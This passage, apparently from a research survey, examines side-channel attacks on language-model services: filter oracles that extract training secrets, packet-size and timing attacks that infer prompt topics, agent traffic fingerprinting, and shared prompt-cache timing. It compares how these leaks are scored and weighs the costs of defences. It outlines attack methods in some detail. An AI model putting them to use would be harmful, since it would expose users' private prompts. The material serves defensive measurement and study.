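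One of their targets was a filter that stops a language model from repeating its training data. If the training data contain a private key that the model has not memorised, the model alone reveals nothing about the key. But an attacker who knows how the key's file begins can get the model to write possible continuations and see which ones the filter blocks. A blocked continuation must be in the training data. The researchers used this method to extract private keys from the training set of a public language model. They also used the same kind of filter to find the cutoff date of the training data for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant.

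Another attack exploited deduplication, the removal of near-identical records before training, which developers use partly because models tend to memorise repeated data. The attacker adds, say, 50 altered copies of a target image, each similar enough to the target to count as its duplicate but not similar enough to the other copies to count as theirs. All 50 copies stay in the training set if the target is absent, but if it is present, the filter treats the whole group as duplicates and removes nearly all of them. The attacker then checks whether the model has learned the altered copies.

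This also undermines differentially private training when deduplication comes first. The guarantee covers a change of one record in the data that reach the training program, but one person's image has now changed about 50 records. The guarantee for that person is as weak as it was for the phone number repeated in 50 records. Each step reduces leakage on its own, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that the two together gave worse privacy than differentially private training alone.

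They also found that filters that look for attacks across many users' queries can reveal what other people have asked. More recent leaks come from shared prompt caches and speculative decoding, which providers added to make their services faster. A score for the model alone would miss all of these, and a provider that adds or changes a component has to measure the whole system again.

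## Whether a score from today's attacks holds against the next one

Even a provider that measures its whole system learns only how well the attacks it tried worked. The score is a lower bound on the leak, and a better attack may raise it. Since 2024, several groups have attacked similar language-model services while providers were changing them, so the results show how far scores can move.

### From token lengths to timing

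*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and other companies revealed the length of each token through packet sizes. Many different sentences can fit the same lengths. Even a sentence missing only a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun has almost 800,000 grammatical completions. The researchers therefore trained one language model to turn lengths into a likely opening sentence, and another to reconstruct each later sentence using the previous one as context. Training on GPT-4's own answers helped, because chatbots have a predictable style.

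In a test on 10,000 answers from GPT-4, the attack recovered the gist of the opening segment (roughly one sentence) 54.5% of the time and came very close to the original meaning 28.9% of the time. For whole answers, the figures were 38.0% and 5.5%. The abstract gives only the figures for the opening segment. The opening often reveals the topic, so an eavesdropper who wants only the topic may not need the rest.

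These rates also depend on what counts as success. The researchers scored how similar each reconstruction was in meaning to the original, on a scale from −1 to 1, and set a pass mark of 0.5, which they called subjective. One reconstruction of a sentence about alcohol replaced "liver function" with "sleep patterns". It scored 0.66 and passed, although an insurer looking for liver disease would have missed the reference to the liver. Raising the pass mark to 0.9 nearly halves the success rate.

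Cloudflare, which runs models for other developers, responded by adding random text of varying length to each token it sends. This hides the tokens' lengths but not their timing. A service that uses speculative decoding or a similar shortcut produces easy passages faster than hard ones, so the timing of an answer depends on its content. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) describes an attack that exploited this timing and kept working after the services had fixed the token-length leak.

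Carlini and Nasr's timing attack on Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, could at first tell which of two known prompts a user had sent only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then noticed that the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which distorted their timings. They estimated the number of tokens from the packet's size, corrected for it, and reached 100%. The improvement came only from better analysis of data an eavesdropper could already see, so a provider that had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the leak.

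On ChatGPT's website, the statistical method that had worked on OpenAI's developer interface was right less than 30% of the time. A simple neural network that used both sizes and timings told medical questions from programming questions with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o, and picked the right language out of ten about half the time.

An attack's score can also fall over time. Carlini and Nasr trained their attack on one day and repeated it for a month. It kept working on the Claude models, slowly got worse on GPT-4, and suddenly dropped to chance on GPT-3.5, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. That drop is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker could record new samples and train again.

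The leak itself can also grow. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took as long to answer easy prompts as hard ones. By April 2024, OpenAI had a version twice as fast on the easy ones, and the attack worked better on it. A provider's old score can therefore be too low even if attackers have learned nothing new.

### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or tested many more models, 28 in all. They sent each model 100 wordings of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each wording 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random extra spaces so that no two prompts were identical, which kept caches from distorting the timings. They held back 20 of the 100 wordings to test the classifiers on phrasings absent from the training data.

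Three classifiers took packet sizes, the delays between packets, or both as input. The first, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network designed for sequences. The third was a version of the language model BERT that processed sizes and delays as if they were words.

The main score was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Recall is the share of target conversations that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. The classifier rates every conversation, and the attacker sets the rating threshold for flagging one. A lower threshold catches more targets but usually brings more false alarms. AUPRC is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and one that rates conversations at random scores the share of targets in the test data, which was probably about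 46% here.

With the best classifier for each model, 13 of the 28 models scored 98% or more and another four scored above 97%. Google's three Gemini models scored between 81.9% and 84.0%, and one of Amazon's models had the lowest score, 71.2%.

The score depended heavily on the choice of classifier. On traffic from Llama 4 Scout, BERT reached 97.6%, LightGBM 89.6% and the LSTM 70.0%. On a smaller Llama model, the LSTM scored 97.8% with packet sizes alone but 76.3% with sizes and timings. An ideal attacker would have ignored the timings, so the lower score reflects the classifier's weakness, not a smaller leak.

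McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 recordings from Microsoft's version of GPT-4o, and all three classifiers also improved as they trained on more of them. BERT did best on this larger set.

They expected longer conversations to reveal more as well but did not test this. Carlini and Nasr had tested it on models they ran themselves. After eight user replies, their attack told medical from coding conversations with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on which shortcut the server used. It was considerably less accurate after a single answer.

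### One conversation in 10,000

Almost half of the conversations that McDonald and Bar Or recorded for each model were about money laundering. On a real network the share would be tiny. Suppose an eavesdropper watches 10,000 harmless conversations for each one on the target topic, and can use either the classifier from the earlier forbidden-topic example, called "broad" here, or a stricter one:

| Classifier | Targets flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Expected flags, right and wrong | Precision |
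|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90% | 1% | 0.9 and 100 | 0.9% |
| Strict | 20% | 0.001% | 0.2 and 0.1 | 67% |

The strict classifier misses four targets in five, but two thirds of its flags are right. Only the strict classifier is worth having for a blackmailer who loses heavily by accusing the wrong person. A government that can carry out many fruitless investigations may prefer the broad one. If an investigation costs 1 unit and finding a target is worth 100, an attacker gains about 20 units per 10,001 conversations by following the strict classifier's flags and loses 11 by following the broad one's. If finding a target is worth 1,000, the attacker gains about 800 units with the broad classifier and 200 with the strict one. The two classifiers are equally valuable when finding a target is worth about 144.

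This difference nearly disappears in a balanced test. With 2,000 target conversations and 2,340 harmless ones, the broad classifier's precision would be 98.7% and the strict one's almost exactly 100%, compared with 0.9% and 67% on the network.

McDonald and Bar Or therefore also estimated precision at 10,000 harmless conversations per target. They reported 100% precision at a recall of 20% for 17 of the 28 models, and at a recall of 50% for eight of those. But the tests were too small to show that the attack never raises false alarms. Four of the other models had a precision of 10.5% at a recall of 50%, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,340 harmless conversations would give. A reported precision of 100% thus seems to mean no false alarms among roughly that many conversations. A single false alarm would have cut precision to about 1% at a recall of 5%.

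A classifier that raises no false alarms in 2,340 conversations could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.13%, at 95% confidence. At a recall of 20%, its precision on the network could then be as low as 1.5%. Its true precision may well be much higher, since so many models gave the same result, but the experiment can't show whether the classifier is a nearly perfect surveillance tool or a poor one. Microsoft warned that the precision figures were projections from limited data.

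An eavesdropper can also combine several conversations by the same person. Suppose one user in 10,000 regularly asks about the topic, and the eavesdropper acts only if the broad classifier flags both of two conversations by the same user. If the errors are independent, the eavesdropper still catches 81% of the users who ask about the topic and wrongly picks out 0.01% of the others. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%, although the classifier and the leak per conversation haven't changed.

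### What the fixes left

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Random padding lowered the attack's AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in batches of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and adding dummy packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% while typically doubling or tripling the traffic. Some other models were easier to protect. For xAI's Grok 3 mini, dummy packets cut the score based on packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1%.

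It is hard to say how much protection the padding gave. In the main experiment, the same classifier scored 91.3% on the same model without padding, lower than the 92.9% it scored against the padded version. The second measurement used new recordings and may have had a different mix of target and harmless conversations, and either can change AUPRC. The drop from 97.5% to 92.9% is probably real because both figures come from the same round of tests, but nobody could tell from 92.9% alone whether a service had a defence.

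Batching was also a less predictable defense than the simulations suggested. Simulated batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most models, but Alibaba's two Qwen models already sent an average of 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored about 99% on both.

A month before *Whisper Leak*, *NetEcho* examined seven kinds of deployment and attacked six. Where the service sent tokens in batches or padded part of its traffic, its attacks still picked the correct topic from ten between 73% and 94% of the time. One reason was that a fix by the company running the model does not necessarily protect the applications built on it. A medical chatbot, for example, may receive padded batches from its supplier and then send the answer to its users one token at a time. *NetEcho* did not attack the seventh kind, which combined batching with full padding and included OpenAI's and Google's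 own chatbots, so its results don't show that full padding fails.

The attack's average success rate of 95% for recovering conversations is also less impressive than it sounds. A reconstruction passed if it was at least 50% similar to the original. The attack starts by retrieving conversations with similar traffic from the attacker's own collection. In the medical tests, these were already about 69% similar to the originals on average, on the same kinds of measure, before any reconstruction, partly because the prompts were so alike.

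Padding that hides the length of words may leave other patterns untouched. AI agents, which use tools as well as write text, pause while a search runs and then send a burst of data when it finishes. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, an attack that recognises such patterns. It identified which of 50 agents someone was using, with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only if both are high. The median F1 stayed above 0.80 when the traffic also included agents that were not in the classifier's training data.

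Somebody who often uses a diagnostic agent may be a doctor. Zhang and colleagues ranked 12 groups of occupations for each person based on the agents that person used. The correct group was among the top three for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs with high exposure to language models, but for only 58.9% when they included every occupation. For 49 real users, the figure was 69.1%.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (September 2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested how much of this kind of leak would remain if packet sizes revealed nothing. They recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, then removed every feature based on size or volume. Their classifier still identified the task 54% to 59% of the time, down from 85% to 86% with all the features.

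### Shared caches and local machines

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes how unusually fast replies from a shared cache can reveal a chatbot's hidden system prompt. PromptPeek, a 2025 attack, reconstructs other users' prompts piece by piece, and according to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) it can recover them in full.

Outsiders can test whether a commercial service has such a cache. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) describes statistical tests for a difference in response times. The evidence gets weaker as the prompts get shorter. Response times are also noisy. When the researchers sent one prompt to an OpenAI service 25 times in a row, some replies took less than 40 milliseconds and others more than 110. Like the leak-detection tests for chips, such an audit can show that a cache exists but not how much anyone could learn from it.

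*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) cites a classifier from *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* that recognised 99% of cached prompts and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the others. How much these errors matter depends on how many guesses the attacker has to make. With 1,000 wrong guesses for every right one, about three in four apparent hits would be false, though the attacker could test them again.

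Abu Bakar then measured the signal on a working server with real users, using AUROC, the chance that a random cached prompt gets a faster reply than a random uncached one. A score of 0.5 means no signal. The score was 0.650 under ordinary traffic and fell to 0.531 when additional requests overlapped with about 61% of the measurement time. It rose slightly to 0.574 at the highest overlap. Any steady extra traffic caused most of the drop, and adding more made little difference. The signal also dropped sharply on a larger setup with two graphics processors. Two small trials with different server software were inconclusive.

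A busy server makes the attack take more work but doesn't necessarily stop it. The cached prompt was faster in 79% of paired comparisons with no extra traffic, and in 63% when two programs were sending extra requests. If the errors are independent, an attacker on the busier server can be right about 80% of the time by making nine comparisons and going with the majority, which is about as often as with a single comparison when there is no extra traffic.

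Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the gap between fast and slow replies also depends on the size of the model, the length of the shared text and the hardware. The gap was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters and clear for one with 70 billion. A newer graphics processor narrowed it by processing uncached text faster. The leak may therefore shrink when a provider upgrades its hardware and grow when it moves to a larger model.

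People who run models on their own computers avoid eavesdroppers and shared servers, but other programs on the same machine might still spy on them. Earlier attacks of this type worked only with particular hardware settings or types of model. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) exploited a step that every language model needs. A model produces each token as a number, and software looks up the matching text in a table. Different tokens use different parts of the table, which leaves faint traces in the processor's cache. A program without special privileges can observe these traces if it runs on the same processor core, and the attacker uses a language model to turn the noisy sequence into likely text.

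The researchers demonstrated the attack on a laptop and a desktop computer, with two models and two widely used software packages, and on the AI agent OpenClaw. A user who had checked their setup against the earlier attacks and found none of the risky settings would have had no reason to expect this one.

Some recent attacks reveal much less. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes how a program on one graphics processor can estimate the length of an answer that a model is generating on another. In the main tests, its estimates scored 0.95 or more against the true lengths for five models. When the model determined the length of its answer, the rank correlation was 0.71 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The attack ran to completion on six of nine fresh attempts with the larger models. The researchers did not claim that it outperformed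 a simpler sign of activity.

### Why the scores can't be compared

These studies use different scales, and the same number can mean very different things. The results for network traffic alone include the following, with the score that someone would get by guessing at random:

| What the attacker infers | Score from guessing | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical or programming question | 50% accuracy | 79–82% |
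| Language, out of ten | 10% accuracy | 48–49% |
| Agents' task, out of ten | 10% accuracy | 85–86% |
| User's occupation, with three guesses at 12 groups | 25% accuracy | 59–74% |
| Money laundering or another topic | about 46% AUPRC | 71–100% |

An attack that identified a user's language from ten options with 49% accuracy must have extracted at least 0.71 bit, while one that distinguished two topics with 82% accuracy needed only 0.32 bit. These minimums come from Fano's inequality, which links an attacker's error rate to the information they have, and assume that the ten languages were equally common, as were the two topics. The leak with more bits is not necessarily worse, because a user's language may already be obvious from the country they are in.

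The attackers also have different kinds of access. An internet provider can record encrypted packets for millions of people without being able to test guesses against a shared cache. Another customer of the same service can test guesses without seeing anybody's packets. A program on the user's own computer doesn't need to do either. Padding the packets would not stop the other customer or the program, so a single ranking by score would not help the service's operator much in choosing a defence.

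A score can also depend on when the attack was run. Soleimani and colleagues had predicted private attributes of ChatGPT users from bursts of tokens. *NetEcho* later tried to identify topics from the number of tokens in each group sent by GPT-4o, and its accuracy was 10% to 11% with ten possible topics, which is no better than guessing. OpenAI may have changed its service in between, or *NetEcho* may have used the signal less well. The two results can't show which explanation is right, because the attacks also targeted different secrets.

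### What a shared benchmark would need

Pouryousef and colleagues built their benchmark because of this problem. It contains 60,000 recorded conversations, made by sending 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models on the researchers' own server. Everyone who uses it works with the same traffic and tries to infer the same things. Their classifier identified the model with an average accuracy of 97.7%. From the response alone, it identified which of six types of prompt was sent, such as code or a summary, 67.4% of the time, although the abstract gives 76.7%. Adding the request and many more features lowered the score to 65.1%, another case of a classifier doing worse with more information.

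They also estimated the leak in bits. The sizes of bursts in the response revealed 3.02 of a possible 3.32 bits about which of ten models was running. They argued that this figure describes the traffic and not any particular classifier. That is an advantage over accuracy, but the estimate still relies on a statistical approximation and applies only to these ten models and 60 prompts.

Small changes reduced the classifier's accuracy. Rewording the prompts lowered it from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing how randomly the models chose their words lowered it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. However, the classifier had learned from the original settings, so an attacker who trained on the new ones might regain much of the lost accuracy. A fair test of a defence would let the attacker train on defended traffic.

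A benchmark for surveillance would also need far more harmless conversations. Every recording in this one belongs to a category that the classifier knows, so it can't measure how often an attack raises a false alarm over anything outside those categories. Suppose an attack has 20% recall and one conversation in 10,001 is a target. To show with 95% confidence that at least half of the conversations it flags are targets, researchers would need to test it on about 150,000 harmless conversations without a single false alarm, more than 60 times as many as *Whisper Leak* apparently used in each test.

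Each score would need a comparison with an attacker who sees no traffic, since prompts are partly predictable. Pennas and colleagues found that between 19% and 76% of the prompts in four public collections contained names or other sensitive details. An ordinary language model, used in place of the part of an attack that proposes guesses, recovered hidden details in 23% to 53% of those prompts. A timing attack's score should count only what the attack adds to such guesses.

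The benchmark would have to keep its old traffic recordings and add new ones whenever a service changed. Researchers could then run each new attack on the old traffic and retrain each old attack on the new traffic. Without both tests, they could not tell whether a higher score came from a better attack or from a service that had started to leak more, as GPT-4 did between 2023 and 2024.

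## Whether a measure of value would improve security decisions

Providers can't wait for a better benchmark before deciding which leaks to close. They already have several methods of ranking risks, but these mostly use categories or points and give little indication of what a leaked secret is worth.

### How organisations rate risks now

In NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), an assessor rates an event's likelihood and impact, each from very low to very high, and looks up the resulting risk in a table. A low likelihood and a very high impact give a moderate risk, as do a moderate likelihood and a moderate impact. A leak with a small chance of sending a dissident to prison could therefore get the same rating as one that sometimes embarrasses a shopper. The assessor also has to decide how much impact a leaked prompt has, which is what a measure of value is supposed to determine.

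Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, rates the effort an attack takes. Evaluators give points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment, then add them up. Suppose an attack like *Whisper Leak* took a proficient programmer (3 points) up to a month (4 points), with easy access to the traffic (1 point), and needed only public knowledge of the product and ordinary computers (no points). The total of 8 is in the lowest band of the standard's general scale. The attack would get the same total against a hospital's chatbot as against a recipe chatbot, because the points cover only the attacker's effort.

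### Scoring a leak from a shared cache

Software companies commonly rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. In the current version, described in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, what obstacles the attacker must overcome, what the victim has to do, and how much damage the attack does.

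The timing leak in vLLM's shared prompt cache scored 2.6 under CVSS version 3.1, which counts as low, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025). The score describes an attack that requires an ordinary account, is complex to carry out, depends on some action by the victim and reveals only limited confidential information. CVELogic's *vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* splits the score into 1.2 for ease of attack and 1.4 for impact. If the analysts had rated the loss of confidentiality as high, the same formula would have given 3.6 for impact and a total of 4.8, a medium score.

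The US government's NVD entry, *CVE-2025-46570 Detail* (2025), has no CVSS version 4 score, but two companies have published their own descriptions of the flaw. Cybersecurity Help's *Information Exposure Through Timing Discrepancy in vLLM* (2026) describes an attack that meets no special protections but requires certain conditions on the server and a deliberate action by the victim. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-46570 vllm* describes an attack that must get round a protection but requires no special conditions and only normal use of the system by the victim.

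FIRST's definitions seem to favor a mixture of the two descriptions. An undefended cache has nothing to stop the attacker, the victim's text must still be in the cache, and the victim only has to send a prompt. Despite their disagreement, both descriptions fall into the same one of CVSS's 270 severity groups if the analyst ignores whether anybody has exploited the flaw yet.

The score accounts for value much less well. An analyst can rate the loss of confidentiality only as none, low or high. A small disclosure can count as high if it does direct, serious harm, and FIRST's example is an administrator's password. A prompt about an illness might also count as high, depending on the analyst.

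Several other facts about value have no effect on the score:

- The number of customers affected and the money they lose are outside the scope of CVSS, so a leak gets the same score with a hundred users or a hundred million.
- A field called "value density" records whether one attack yields few resources or many, as with a single email account or a central mail server. By design, it never changes the score.
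- A customer can record how much confidentiality matters to them, but the default is already the highest setting. A recipe service can lower its score this way, but a clinic can't raise one.

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that the base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. But companies that publish scores usually supply only the base part of the score and leave their customers to add the rest.

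The leak's official status can also mislead. NVD lists it as patched in vLLM 0.9.0. According to Pennas and colleagues, vLLM responded to the disclosure by adding an optional "salt", a value added to a request so that only requests with the same salt can share cached text. By default, vLLM still doesn't separate users. An operator could install the new version and mark the problem as solved while cached text is still shared between users.

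### What the rules for AI say

NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev et al.) doesn't list side channels in its index of attacks. Most entries name what an attacker does or obtains, such as "model extraction" and "prompt extraction". The catalogue also doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends too heavily on how people use a system.

Two other documents define security by the attackers it should withstand. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks providers to set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker they intend to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research institute RAND, describes five security levels, from one that stops amateurs to one that could withstand the most capable states. It also lists side channels, including stray electromagnetic signals, among the ways to steal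 weights.

Neither document requires an estimate of how many bits a side channel leaks or what those bits are worth. This omission may not matter much for weights, because a company that has decided to keep a capable state from stealing its model already treats the model as extremely valuable, and a more exact price probably wouldn't change its plans. But both documents are mainly about protecting models, so they help less with users' prompts, whose value varies far more.

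### How providers decided without a measure

When Microsoft published its account of *Whisper Leak*, it named OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and itself as companies that had deployed protections. It did not list Google, Amazon or Alibaba, whose models McDonald and Bar Or had also tested, and it gave no reasons. These companies had not necessarily refused to act. Google's and Amazon's models had been among the harder ones to attack, which might have made a fix seem less urgent, but Alibaba's had been easy to attack.

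Microsoft judged its fix by how well the attack still worked and didn't publish a threshold for "practical risk". It also advised users to avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, or to use a VPN, which hides their traffic from others on the network. This leaves part of the protection to users, who know better than any provider what their secrets are worth, but few will have heard of the leak.

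Most commercial providers have also limited who shares a cache. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI keeps a separate cache for each organisation and that Google keeps one for each project. Anthropic recently switched from separate caches for each organisation to separate caches for each workspace, a smaller unit within an organisation. No provider seems to have published a calculation to support its choice.

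Makers of confidential-computing hardware, which keeps a program's memory encrypted even from the server's owner, specify which attacks their guarantees exclude. AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP excludes attacks through the processor's caches and leaves programmers to write sensitive code that resists them. In 2025, after researchers defeated such protections with devices attached to a server's memory, Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks were out of scope. A customer can learn from these exclusions who is responsible for a leak, but not how large it is. The exclusions are the same for a bank renting a locked data centre and a dissident group renting a stranger's machine, though the dissident group has much more to fear from a physical attack.

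### How much sharing a cache saves and leaks

A shared cache is a harder case than padding packets because the full defence, a separate cache for each user, requires noticeably more computing.

CacheSolidarity, which Pennas and colleagues introduced in March 2026, is designed to keep most of the saving from caching. It records which user first created each piece of cached text. When a second user reuses a piece, the system allows it but flags the piece. After that, other users can reuse text up to the flag but not beyond it. Many people can therefore share a common opening such as "Write an email to", while someone who tries one name after another will soon stop getting fast replies.

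In tests, the system reused up to 70% more cached text than separate caches did and cut response times by up to 30%. On average across workloads, it stayed within 5–10% of unrestricted sharing. The extra checks took 0.007 milliseconds per request.

CacheSolidarity protected about 96% of sensitive prompts in the researchers' simulated attacks. It can't protect a secret that the attacker guesses on the first try. It also can't protect a secret in the first piece of cached text, because there is no earlier piece to flag. Pennas and colleagues say that only complete separation is reliable for anyone who needs absolute security.

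In November, Sun and Xiao (2026) showed in *Where the Savings Go* that the remaining leak can be much larger for a different attacker. Most earlier work looked at how quickly the attacker's own guess gets a reply, while Sun and Xiao looked at the requests queued behind it. A server processes text in steps, each with a limited number of tokens, so if it can skip part of one request, everything behind that request moves forward. On an idle server, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

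An attacker can therefore send short requests before and after a guess and time those instead of the guess itself. Sun and Xiao measured how well this works by the attacker's "advantage", which is the chance that the attacker says "cached" when the text is cached minus the chance of saying so when it isn't. Answering at random scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. When recorded traffic from a real service took up to half of one server's capacity, a single guess had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

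This defeats defences that delay only the reply to the guess. Mirage is probably vulnerable too, since the server works on other requests during its delays, though Sun and Xiao didn't test it. Random delays on every reply work only if they are long. Noise of 20 milliseconds left the attacker's advantage above 0.98 in most tests on an idle server, and cutting the advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds.

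The attack had an advantage of about 0.98 against CacheSolidarity the first time another user's text was reused. The flags also leaked information, because they determine how much of a later prompt the server can skip. These results are compatible with the 96% figure because Pennas and colleagues simulated attackers trying to fill in an unknown detail, while Sun and Xiao assumed an attacker who already has the exact text and wants to know whether somebody has sent it. Sun and Xiao's attacker could find out who is circulating a banned pamphlet on a company's server, at least if the company has few users, but could not read a stranger's medical question.

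The attack has other limits. When four servers took requests in turn, a single guess had an advantage of at most 0.11, because it usually reached the wrong server. Sun and Xiao didn't test the attack on any commercial service.

### Why speed and secrecy conflict

Sun and Xiao proved that no clever design can remove this conflict completely. Suppose a system limits the attacker's advantage to ε, and k other customers have sent some text. Then the average benefit that one customer gets from those copies is at most

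R × k × ε

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes for that customer. The reason is that a customer can only benefit from a faster reply by receiving it, and anyone who receives it can also measure it.

When replies take between 0 and 1 second and ε is 0.01, sharing can save a customer at most 0.05 seconds on average if five other customers have sent the same text. If 200 others have sent it, the limit is 2 seconds, which has no effect because no reply takes that long. The theorem therefore allows little saving on text that only a few people use, but it may leave room for sharing popular templates, which are also less likely to be secret.

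If ε is zero, customers gain nothing from one another's text. The provider can still save computing work by skipping cached text and then holding each reply until it would have been ready without the cache. But it can't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a margin to the delay. On a busy server, these margins could cancel the time saved by one 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how well the provider can predict the timing.

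Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches for any groups that need protection from each other. They say that sharing a cache between such groups means choosing to accept some leakage, and a provider can't make that choice sensibly without some idea of how much harm the leakage could do.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for 100,000 people on one shared cache and could give each of them a separate one. The expected loss from continuing to share is

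loss per exposed user × number of exposed users × yearly chance of an attack

The company should separate the caches if this exceeds the cost of doing so.

The number of exposed users is the easiest input to estimate. The rates that Pennas and colleagues found in three collections of chats imply that a language model could recover sensitive details from 5.5% to 14.3% of prompts. If each user has one prompt in the cache during an attack, 5,500 to 14,300 users are exposed.

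The chance of an attack is harder to estimate. According to GitHub's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r*, a standard score called EPSS estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw within 30 days. For the vLLM leak, Fluid Attacks listed 0.036% and CVELogic 0.18%, which would be about 0.4% and 2% over a year. These figures are for an attack on anyone who runs the software, not on one company. But probing a cache looks much like ordinary use, so attacks may go unnoticed. The example uses a middle value of 2% and an upper value of 10%.

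The remaining two inputs are illustrative. The loss per exposed user ranges from $1, for a slightly embarrassing detail, to $1,000, for something that might make a person lose some work. Separate caches cost between $4,000 and $40,000 a year in extra computing. The last column shows the expected loss when one input varies and the others keep their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Expected loss, low to high |
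|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per exposed user | $1 | $30 | $1,000 | $180 to $180,000 |
| Exposed users | 5,500 | 9,000 | 14,300 | $3,300 to $8,580 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.4% | 2% | 10% | $1,080 to $27,000 |
| Cost of separate caches | $4,000 | $12,000 | $40,000 | $5,400 throughout |

With the middle values, the expected loss is $5,400 and separate caches cost $12,000, so the company should keep sharing a cache. A higher loss per user, a higher chance of attack or a lower cost of separation could each reverse the decision. The number of exposed users, which is the input with the best evidence, could not reverse it alone.

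The loss per user matters most because it has by far the widest range. If a company could narrow that range to between $20 and $60, the chance of attack would matter more. But few companies could justify so narrow a range for a general chatbot, whose users ask about anything from pasta to leaving a violent partner.

However, the company only needs to know whether the average exposed user would lose more than about $67. Above that amount, separate caches are worth their cost if the other inputs are at their middle values. A therapy service or a recipe service can probably answer that question immediately. The operator of a general chatbot might find that its average is well above $67 because a few users would lose a great deal. It could then give separate caches only to people who ask for them or to its medical and legal products.

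### What better leakage figures would change

CacheSolidarity is the company's third option. Suppose it costs $3,000 a year and leaves 4% of the expected loss, in line with the share of prompts it failed to protect. The next table adds each defence's yearly cost to the expected loss that remains. It also includes a hypothetical case in which better attacks cause half the original loss despite the defence.

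| Option | Total if a user loses $30 | Total if a user loses $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cache | $5,400 | $180,000 |
| CacheSolidarity, 4% of the loss remains | $3,216 | $10,200 |
| CacheSolidarity, half of the loss remains | $5,700 | $93,000 |
| Separate caches | $12,000 | $12,000 |

If CacheSolidarity works as well as in its designers' tests, it is the cheapest option in both columns. If half of the loss remains, it costs slightly more than no defence in the first column and far more than separate caches in the second. The company therefore needs a good measurement of leakage to decide whether to trust a partial defence. Such a measurement is much less important for choosing between full sharing and full separation, which depends more on how much users stand to lose.

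These calculations count the users' losses. A company that counted only its own fines and lost customers might get a much lower figure and leave a leak open even though closing it would be worthwhile for the public.

### The case against putting a number on it

Taking all the low values in the first table gives an expected loss of $22, and taking all the high ones gives $1.43 million, so the figure of $5,400 is far less precise than it looks. A manager who sees only that figure might reject a $6,000 defence with more confidence than the calculation justifies. The high and low estimates also assume that one attack reaches every exposed user, which is probably too pessimistic.

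The loss also depends on who is attacking, so to calculate an average loss, the company has to assume a mix of attackers, largely by guesswork. If a new government starts prosecuting people for what they ask a model, last year's average is no longer useful.

A simple rule, such as closing any leak that is cheap to close, may work as well as estimating the leak's value and cost much less. OpenAI and Microsoft didn't need to estimate users' losses to decide that a little random text was worth sending. In the worked example, a complete defence that cost $500 a year would be worthwhile if exposed users lost more than about $3 each on average, so a company could adopt it without doing the calculation and nearly always be right.

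An organisation can also consider value without attaching a number to it. CERT/CC's *Value Density* is part of a decision scheme from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws. It rates how useful a flaw is to attackers by judging whether an attack yields few resources or many and whether attackers can automate it. Probing a cache that serves thousands of people would rate highly on both criteria, while holding a probe to somebody's Raspberry Pi would rate low on both. These ratings probably put the two leaks in the right order without anyone having to estimate what a prompt is worth.

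Rules like these are persuasive for cheap defences and obvious differences. They give much less guidance on a shared cache, where the defence may add noticeably to the computing bill and the harm varies widely between users. A rule to close any leak that is cheap to fix also requires somebody to decide what counts as cheap, by comparing the cost with some idea of the benefit.

### Choices that already imply values

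The main reply to the sceptics is that a provider puts a value on leaks whenever it decides whether to prevent them, even if it never writes that value down. If the company in the example pays $12,000 for separate caches, it is acting as if the average exposed user would lose at least $67, and if it declines, it is acting as if the loss were smaller. Writing the figure down lets other people object to it, and users' representatives might have more to say about "$67 per person" than about a score of 2.6.

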